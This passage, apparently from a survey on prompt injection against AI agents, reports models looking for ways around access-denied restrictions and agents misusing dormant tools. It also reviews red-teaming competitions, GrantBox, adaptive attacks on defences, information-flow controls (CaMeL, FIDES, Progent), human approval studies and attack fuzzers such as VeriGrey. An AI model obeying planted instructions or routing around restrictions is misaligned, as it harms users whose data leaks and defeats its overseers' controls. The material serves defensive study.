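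The rates are also calculated over every attempt, including beginners' first drafts. Counted by scenario, participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, emphasises that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no plateau. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells testing and monitoring, but the curves in the paper support it.

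Still, the competition offers some good evidence for training. Scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31, not statistically significant), while the model's family mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly equal science scores but attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a family's training recipe matters more than its raw capability. That is a reasonable reading, though the laboratories do not publish their full recipes. Training specifically against injection also does not guarantee strong resistance, since Meta's SecAlign, which was trained this way, was among the open-weight models that generally did worse than Claude and GPT. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests using such comparisons to help users choose a model.

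After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

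Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools are available. The bound holds only for attackers whose skill is similar to that of the competition's participants. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

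The competition has a larger gap for dormant permissions, because the organisers deliberately chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing and left other cases to future work. An agent sorting email might mark the wrong message as read, but the organisers designed no scenario to make it call a tool from an unrelated part of its job. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a support ticket could lead an agent to use assign_role.

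### GrantBox

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to 10 real MCP servers with 122 tools that use sensitive privileges. The servers manage cloud infrastructure, email, files and other resources, and run in a container that the researchers can reset after an attack.

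A language model wrote 100 ordinary user requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It presented each malicious request as a natural part of some work and gave a plausible reason for it. Zhang and colleagues paired every ordinary request with five malicious ones chosen at random, giving 500 attack cases for each model in each of two modes. Because the pairing was random, many of the attacks probably called for tools that the user's request did not need, but the researchers do not report those cases separately.

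In March 2026 they tested four models with no added defences. An attempt was one run of an agent on one attack case.

| Model | Chooses each step as it goes | Plans first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The average over both modes was 84.8%. All four models have newer successors, which the study does not cover.

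Planning first probably helps because the agent commits to a series of steps before it reads the attacker's text, so a call outside the plan stands out. AgentDojo's filter took the other tools away, but a plan in GrantBox only guided the model, which usually departed from it. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with a plan than without one. Planning also makes it harder for an agent to handle surprises.

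The models often paused for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting infrastructure, particularly when they had produced a plan first. Attacks that tampered with a user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in most tests, perhaps because such changes look harmless.

It would be a mistake to set 84.8% beside the competition's 0.5% to 8.5% and conclude that one of the studies must be wrong.

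| | Gray Swan competition | GrantBox |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the attacks | people, revising as they went | a language model, in advance |
| One attempt | any distinct attack that a participant tried, including drafts | one run with a finished attack |
| Concealment from the user | required in most scenarios | not required |
| Harmful action | related to the user's task | paired with the user's task at random |
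| Overall success rate | 3.2% | 84.8% |

Both studies tested GPT-5. In the competition, it was among the models that took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, before any check for concealment, so the concealment rule accounts for little of the gap between that rate and 90.2%. The drafts must account for some of the gap, and the different scenarios and ways of presenting the attack could account for much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they decided that an attack had succeeded, so their absolute figures deserve some caution. Their comparison between the two modes is more reliable because it used the same models, tools and attacks in both.

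### Adaptive attacks on published defences

People usually test a defence against existing attacks, but an attacker can study the finished defence and write something to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted attacks to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to Dziemian and colleagues, adaptive attacks could easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. A low success rate for fixed attacks can mean little, as with Meta-SecAlign, where the rate rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attacks.

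Classifiers have the same problem. The attacker needs a text that the classifier passes and the agent obeys. Such a text is harder to find than one that meets only one of these conditions, but with enough attempts the attacker can search for one.

Adversarial training partly answers this objection, because the attacker adapts during training. The failure of earlier defences therefore does not show that models trained this way will fail as badly. It does suggest testing them with a different attacker from the one used in training, since a high score against the same automated attacker may mean only that the model has learned to resist that attacker's usual methods.

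### Results for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report published at the model's release, includes both kinds of test. In OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacks' success rate per attempt therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Results were less favorable in the outside test, where Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 8.5% across the scenarios for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a rate of 8.5% in the earlier competition, but that was for single attempts, most of them poor, while the new figure allows 15 attempts with attacks already selected from competitions.

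Attacks on Anthropic's models have succeeded even less often on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder reports that the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. When Opus 5 was tested as a browser agent with Anthropic's own software around it, attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is only approximate, since Gray Swan adds new attacks over time and the two companies may have used different sets of attacks.

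Readers can't always compare laboratories' injection results, even approximately, because the laboratories disclose different amounts. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that Anthropic gave results for four settings, including rates over repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

Testing has continued with the models released since. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card for Claude Fable 5.2, which has a section on prompt injection in agents. The reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* cover both misuse and agent behaviour.

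The published rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 don't separate permissions that the user's task needs from those it doesn't. OpenAI describes the harmful actions in Gray Swan's benchmark by type, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. The benchmark grew out of a competition whose first edition used only actions related to the user's task. The clearest evidence on unrelated permissions is still Google DeepMind's November 2026 experiment, in which the strongest attacker made Gemini 4 Argon call an unrelated tool in about a third of the scenarios. Most of the calls the attacker requested were harmless, so the model may be less likely to call assign_role.

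### When the model is the only barrier

Because this approach relies on one trained model to protect every permission, a successful attack on that model can expose them all. In the Gray Swan competition, a single attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording.

The protection is also specific to the model, so a developer who switches to a cheaper one may lose most of it without changing anything else. The competition illustrates this risk, since the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model tested.

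Training also can't help when the harness has discarded the record of who wrote a request. Other mistakes involve no attacker. OpenAI tested what its models did after meeting a restriction, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside controls that might have stopped the model. The improvement is large, but a model that resists nearly every injection may still use a dormant permission on its own initiative.

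The laboratories don't present training as enough by itself either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The company continues to combine training with monitoring and other safeguards. The more damage one successful attack can do, the lower the success rate has to be. Dziemian and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from determining its actions.

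## Third approach: enforce limits outside the model

Training lowers the chance that a model will follow a planted instruction, but a developer can't test every instruction an attacker might plant. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce limits regardless of what the model reads. For example, if the harness blocks emails that would send one customer's record to another, the block works even when the request came from a ticket the developer never tested, because it depends only on the call and its data.

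Removing a tool is the bluntest limit of this kind. A finer check can leave send_email_to_customer connected and refuse only some emails. To do that, the code needs information about where an email's contents came from, which the call alone doesn't provide.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, splits the agent into two models, following a proposal that Willison made in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

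1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the data that the tools return. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which sets out the tool calls and how results pass between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. It stores each result in a variable that the planning model cannot see.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a summary or an address, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
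4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a staff member asks the support agent to summarise ticket 4,512 and leave a note. The planning model writes a program that calls read_ticket, search_help_articles and write_internal_note. The ticket contains instructions to open another customer's record and email it to the sender. The quarantined model may well follow them, but it can only return a strange summary. The program has no call to read_any_record or send_email_to_customer, and the ticket cannot add one, so both permissions, though still granted, stay dormant throughout this run.

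The fixed plan helps less when the job itself involves records and email. Say the company also wants the agent to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The program reads the ticket, has the quarantined model extract a customer number, opens that record, drafts a reply and emails it to the ticket's author. An attacker could give another customer's number and receive a reply based on that customer's record. Every call is in the plan, so splitting the models would not stop the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of such a leak, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

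The labels stop the attack. Staff and the account's owner may read the record, while staff and the attacker may read the ticket. A reply based on both may go only to people allowed to read both, which here means staff. The recipient is not on the staff, so the policy function blocks the call. A customer who asks about her own account may read both the record and her ticket, so the reply to her is sent. This works only if the owner's name comes from the customer database, because the attacker could put a false name in the ticket.

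### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same two-model idea with a more flexible planner. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the labels combine as follows:

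T with U gives U

{A, B, C} with {B, C, D} gives {B, C}

FIDES then applies two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may run only if trusted data produced both the request and its arguments. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. A developer can loosen the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

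The planner chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but receives variable names in place of untrusted results. It can pass a variable to another tool without reading the contents. If it does read them, the whole prompt becomes untrusted, and the first policy then blocks consequential calls.

A middle course would help the support agent decide when to call escalate_ticket. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether the ticket reports a stolen account and restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy can accept a single bit of untrusted information where it would reject free text. A customer could still force a "yes" by lying, but could not use that answer to request somebody's record.

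### Rules in Progent

Progent leaves the agent's design alone and puts a checker between the agent and its tools. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues define rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For the ticket summary, the rules might be:

- allow read_ticket if the number is 4512
- allow search_help_articles with any query
- allow write_internal_note if the ticket is 4512

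The checker blocks any call that matches no rule. If the planted ticket leads the model to request read_any_record, the call fails.

Writing such rules for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection could manipulate that model too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical comparisons exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, but somebody has to approve any that add permissions. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

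Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, but its rules don't track where an argument's contents came from. For the account questions, a rule could restrict emails to the ticket's author but could not check whose record an email contained.

### Security and utility

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where each attempt paired a user's task with an attacker's. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. Hiding untrusted text was not enough on its own, because the planner could still open a variable and read the injection.

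Without any attack, FIDES with its checks on completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, averaging 50% across the four workplaces compared with 84%. It completed more tasks with a better model, going from 41% in the travel workplace with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Progent's results look better. With GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent still completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Progent probably reduces utility less because the agent can read untrusted text and still act, as long as the rules allow the action. With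 the newer Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues report the most informative recent figures for CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under one coordinator and ran each agent with CaMeL. They tested each model on 949 attempts, each a single run of a user task with a planted instruction. They set no data policies, so the October 2026 results measure only the fixed plan.

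| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks. The rates for Claude Fable 5 exclude the tasks it refused, which were more than half of the total.

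The stronger models lost much less utility. They also had less to gain on this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and its task completion rate fell 13 points with it. But these attacks were fixed, and Google DeepMind's November experiment showed that a capable attacker can achieve much more against a model that resists weaker attackers. The fixed plan would give the same protection against weak and capable attackers.

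Another November 2026 test suggests that CaMeL can still greatly reduce task completion when the model is strong. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, wrote 40 attacks that changed the content of an action but not the choice of tools. On GPT-5.6 Luna, 17.5% of them succeeded with no added defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but with CaMeL the agent completed only 27.5% of the user tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to delete suspected injections, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance, but the difference in task completion is too large for that.

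### What the checks still let through

An attacker can also do harm without changing the plan. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary. A planted ticket could make the support agent's note leave out a complaint, or state that staff had already verified the customer's identity. Every call would be legitimate, but an employee who believed the note might then take an action by hand that the agent could not. A stricter policy could require the note's text to come only from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise a stranger's ticket.

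Untrusted data can also affect which branch of a plan runs. If the program escalates urgent tickets, an attacker can make a ticket look urgent. An unnecessary escalation does little harm, but a developer should not let the same yes-or-no answer about urgency trigger a refund.

A policy that is too broad can also allow a harmful flow. If any employee may read any record, an email containing the wrong customer's record passes the check as long as it goes to an employee. The policy also has to cover indirect channels, such as images in internal notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which an attacker who sees a refused call with its arguments may learn about the private data behind them, but seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

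### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve a tool call is also a limit outside the model. The approver may catch a harmful mistake that no rule anticipated, such as an email to the right customer about the wrong order, even when no attack is involved.

Many harnesses never ask the user for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined combinations of destructive MCP tools and the harnesses that might run them. Across 25 applications, the harness prompted the user in 31.9% of combinations. Some servers ask for confirmation themselves, but others leave it to the harness. If every harness prompted unless a tool's annotations declared it read-only or non-destructive, 5.4% of combinations would still run without approval because those tools are mislabeled. Users would also have to answer more prompts.

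When a harness does ask for approval, the information in the request matters a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

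The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
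| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The advantage of the last prompt over the log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The study was also short and every second request was unsafe, so someone who meets one bad request in a thousand will probably be less alert than the participants were.

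Stating the combined effect also requires a monitor that tracks what went into each file. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so an approver who relied on it would have had no warning of the other 13.

Attention also seems to fade with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for code submitted by people to the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, and the paper does not claim to show the cause. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce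 their comments most, which fits a loss of attention better than a considered increase in trust.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since users may approve only because they are tired or under pressure to deliver.

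If a company would otherwise have a person approve every consequential call, policy checks can save that person's attention for the calls that need it and let the agent do more alone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on AgentDojo, assuming that a person must approve any consequential call that a policy has not cleared. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without any approval, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies, 59.1%.

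Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. This saves effort but makes the single approval riskier, because a user who overlooks an extra job planted by an attacker approves that too.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide what the outside code should allow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Drafting policies automatically helps, but an ambiguous request can produce policies that are too broad.

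Labels raise the same difficulty. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clean baseline, but a company has no list of where attacks will appear. If it marks a field as trusted and an attacker can write to it, the checks will let the attacker's text influence consequential calls.

The burden is manageable for the support agent, which has one job and needs only a handful of tools. It is much heavier for a general office assistant, whose users would have to set many of the limits themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines this problem by comparing approval of each action with plain-language rules written by people without software backgrounds.

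CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement about the whole run, such as resolving or escalating every incident before the agent finishes. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planning model's program against such requirements before any tool runs. If some path through the program breaks a requirement, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject a safe plan.

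### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works badly when the user wants the agent to find out what to do. If someone asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email, the required steps are in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the two-model design has no solution for such tasks. In AgentDojo's banking workplace, 44% of tasks depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% in the office workplace. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan before a tool result showed that the task needed another step.

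Branches, yes-or-no questions and vouching for data each recover some of these tasks, either by letting untrusted text influence the agent a little more or by asking a person. A developer cannot let an agent freely follow strangers' instructions and also guarantee that strangers will never direct it.

### Calls outside the checked path

The checks protect only the calls and data that pass through them. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent's code, but it then misses any tools built into the agent. Command-line tools are another gap, because one approved command can start other programs, as in the GitHub assistant. *Flowsh* (2026) extends information-flow control to the agent's shell for this reason.

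Data can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another, as a ticket's text did between the ServiceNow agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read the details from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator passed the summary to a third agent as part of a request. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in their larger test worked this way.

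One proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner never sees the data. This stopped every attack in the test but reduced GPT-5.5's task completion from 73.2% to 66.0% and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%.

The checking code can also have bugs. CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, and the multi-agent version inherits this flaw. An attacker who could exploit it would not need to fool the planning model. But because the flaw is in an ordinary program, a programmer can find it by reading the code, and a correct fix will work for every ticket.

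## Fourth approach: search for failures before release

Programmers can fix a flaw like the one in CaMeL's interpreter only after somebody finds it, which may be after release. Employees were already using Copilot, for example, when Aim Labs found EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes finding and patching an agent's weaknesses before attackers use them. Developers who take this approach attack their own agent, increasingly with software that writes the attacks.

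### The testers' case

The 200 ordinary tickets revealed little about the support agent's nine dormant tools because nobody was trying to make the agent use them. Testers argue that the tickets were poorly chosen and that a better search can correct this. They can start with hostile tickets, record what the agent does with each one, and then concentrate on the tickets that made it do something new, so that they need to try only a small part of the enormous number of possible tool sequences.

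Testers also have advantages over an attacker. They know which tools the agent has, they can log every call, and they can reset a copy of the system and try again until their budget runs out. An outside attacker may learn only whether an attack worked. The search runs against the whole agent, so it can expose mistakes in the harness or in a policy as well as weaknesses in the model.

A modest first step is to try to make the agent use each of its tools at least once. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) automated this for ten programs built with OpenAI's toolkit for agents. Most of the programs combine several agents. The software lists which tools each agent may use and which agents may pass work to each other. A language model then writes a request aimed at each item on the list, and a log records whether the agent made the tool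 call or handover. In the May 2026 results, the requests triggered 54 of the 75 permitted pairs of agent and tool, and 36 of the 48 permitted handovers. The researchers also tried to tempt agents into using forbidden tools, and 23 of 248 attempts led to a violation.

The tests were designed to reach all 75 pairs and still missed 21. Perhaps the agents would never make those calls, or the requests were poorly written. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also warn that an agent can exercise every tool in testing and still be unsafe. If the support agent deletes a test account at a staff member's request, the developer learns that it will call delete_record when asked. The developer needs an adversarial search to find out whether a stranger's ticket could make it do the same.

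### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is automatic testing in which a program makes many altered copies of an input, runs the tested software on each one and checks for failures. It is one of the most productive ways to find security flaws in ordinary software. According to *VeriGrey*, the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects.

A black-box fuzzer uses only the input and the result, while a grey-box fuzzer also uses some information from inside the program, usually which branches of the code ran. If an altered input reaches a new branch, the grey-box fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further, even if nothing has failed. This helps it find failures that require several unusual conditions at once, because it can meet those conditions one at a time.

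This method needs two changes before it suits agents. It needs a measure other than code coverage, because reaching new branches reveals little about which tools an agent has used. It also needs a different way to vary tickets, because random character changes mostly produce nonsense, which the model ignores.

### How VeriGrey works

*VeriGrey* describes a grey-box fuzzer of the same name that tracks tool sequences instead of branches. The tester supplies an agent, a task from an ordinary user and a set of attacker's goals, each with a check that shows whether the agent has carried it out. The search then runs as follows:

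1. VeriGrey adds code to the agent that logs every tool call and its arguments.
2. It writes a simple injection for each goal and runs the agent on the user's task, with the injection in a place that an attacker could control. It stores these injections and the tool sequences they led to.
3. It picks a stored injection and decides how many variants to make. The injection earns one variant if it reached a new tool, one if it produced a new transition (a pair of tools used one after the other), and one if the sequence as a whole was new.
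4. A language model writes the variants, taking into account what the agent did last time.
5. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant. If the agent carries out a goal, VeriGrey records a vulnerability. If it doesn't, but the tool sequence is new, VeriGrey stores the variant so that it can alter it further.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the agent has carried out every goal or the budget of runs is gone.

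Broadly, the variants connect the attacker's goal more closely to the user's task, because models have become good at spotting demands unrelated to that task.

Suppose a tester ran this on the support agent, and the log so far contained only the usual sequence of reading a ticket, searching the help pages and writing a note.

| What a new ticket leads the agent to do | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Variants earned |
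|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, search, write a note | no | no | no | not stored |
| read, search, then stop | no | no | yes | 1 |
| read, search, read a second ticket, write a note | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| read, open another customer's record, write a note | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

If the attacker's goal is to email the record to a stranger, all four tickets have failed, and a black-box fuzzer would treat them alike. VeriGrey prioritizes the last ticket, which has already activated a dormant permission. A variant of that ticket might also get the agent to send the email.

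### What the feedback adds

VeriGrey's developers tested it on AgentDojo and published the results in March 2026. They ran one campaign for each of the 97 user tasks, with up to 100 runs of the agent per campaign. Each campaign had an average of 8.7 attacker goals, which leaves about 11 runs per goal. The figures below, for an agent running on GPT-4.1, give the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once during a campaign, so they are higher than a success rate per attempt would be.

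| Version of the search | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| without tool-sequence feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| without fitting the text to the user's task | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| black-box baseline | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

The 33-point gap between VeriGrey and the baseline overstates the value of the feedback, because the baseline also lacks the better-fitted text. Removing only the feedback lowers the share by 11 points, while removing only the fitting lowers it by nearly 27. The feedback helps most on hard goals, where the share halves without it. This would make sense if it works by rewarding partial progress, since hard goals usually take more steps.

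VeriGrey also beat the baseline with Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% against 36.8%) and Qwen3 235B (81.7% against 67.6%). Both are now old models, like GPT-4.1.

A weak search can make a defence look more effective than it is. On about a third of the tasks, the developers tested a defence that repeats the user's request to GPT-4.1 after every tool call. The defence cut the share of attack goals achieved by the baseline search from 41.2% to 17.4%, but it cut VeriGrey's share only from 69.7% to 65.2%.

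AgentDojo's tool filter worked much better, reducing VeriGrey's share to 17.4%. That is close to the 17% of AgentDojo's pairings in which the filter can't help because the attacker needs no extra tools. The search may therefore have found most of the attacks that the filter leaves possible, although the similarity could be a coincidence.

### VeriGrey on real agents

The developers then tried VeriGrey on Google's Gemini CLI, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They set ten goals and allowed 50 runs for each group of five. VeriGrey achieved nine of the goals and the baseline six. The three extra goals all involved files outside the project folder. Gemini CLI restricted many of its tools to that folder but not its command-line tool, a gap like the one attackers could use in Antigravity. For one of these goals, the agent twice accepted the injected task but failed to carry it out. Each failure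 involved a new command, and a later attempt succeeded.

The one goal VeriGrey missed was to set up a scheduled job that would download and run a program. The agent first had to install missing software, and no variant led it to do so. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program without scheduling it. This counted as a failed attack, although most companies would call it a serious breach.

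VeriGrey also rewrote ten malicious skills from OpenClaw's public marketplace, with up to 20 runs for each. The original skills worked only one time in ten with each of the three models OpenClaw used. After rewriting, all ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The study does not include these models' successors. The test also had no black-box baseline, so it shows that rewriting works but not how much the tool-sequence feedback contributed.

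### Searches that see only the outcome

A company that buys an agent from another firm may be unable to log the agent's tool calls. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box fuzzer for this situation. The fuzzer's only feedback is whether each attack succeeded, which provides very little information if most attacks fail.

AgentVigil compensates in three ways. It starts from a large collection of known injections, so that some succeed early. It scores each injection by how often it works, with a bonus for succeeding on a task where all earlier injections had failed. And it divides its runs between variants of injections that have done well and variants of injections it has rarely tried. AgentVigil uses "coverage" to mean the share of attack tasks that have succeeded, rather than the tool sequences reached, as in VeriGrey.

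AgentVigil succeeded on 71% of 142 attack tasks against an AgentDojo agent running on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with 38% for AgentDojo's handwritten attacks. However, its starting collection had already reached 63%, so ten rounds of searching added only eight percentage points. The resulting injections also transferred badly to some other models. They succeeded on only 3% of the same tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12% for the handwritten attacks. A developer who changes models therefore can't just rerun the attacks that an earlier search found.

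OpenAI's GPT-Red has more information to work with, since it can usually read what the target did and revise its attack. OpenAI compared revising attacks with making separate attempts, using an older attacking model against a GPT-5-series model. Given the same number of tries, the attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attacks, and the advantage grew with more tries.

In another experiment, published in July 2026, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack on a simulated copy, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't name the agent's model. The failures also occurred in the live system, which supports the testers' practice of searching on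 a copy, where mistakes do no harm.

Sometimes the harmful text is already in the agent's surroundings, as in a delayed attack. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for such text by varying its tests until the agent retrieves the planted instructions and reveals them. A company could use this kind of search to look for injections among the support agent's 40,000 stored tickets.

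### SafeAudit: failures without an attacker

An agent can also misuse a permission when everyone involved is honest. In an example from *Who Tests the Testers?*, a user asks an email agent to forward the quarterly financial results to the billing head. The agent searches the contacts and finds two matches, an employee and an outside contractor. It picks the first result and sends confidential figures to the contractor.

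The paper's tool, SafeAudit, generates cases like this and estimates how many of them an existing safety benchmark would have prepared the agent for.

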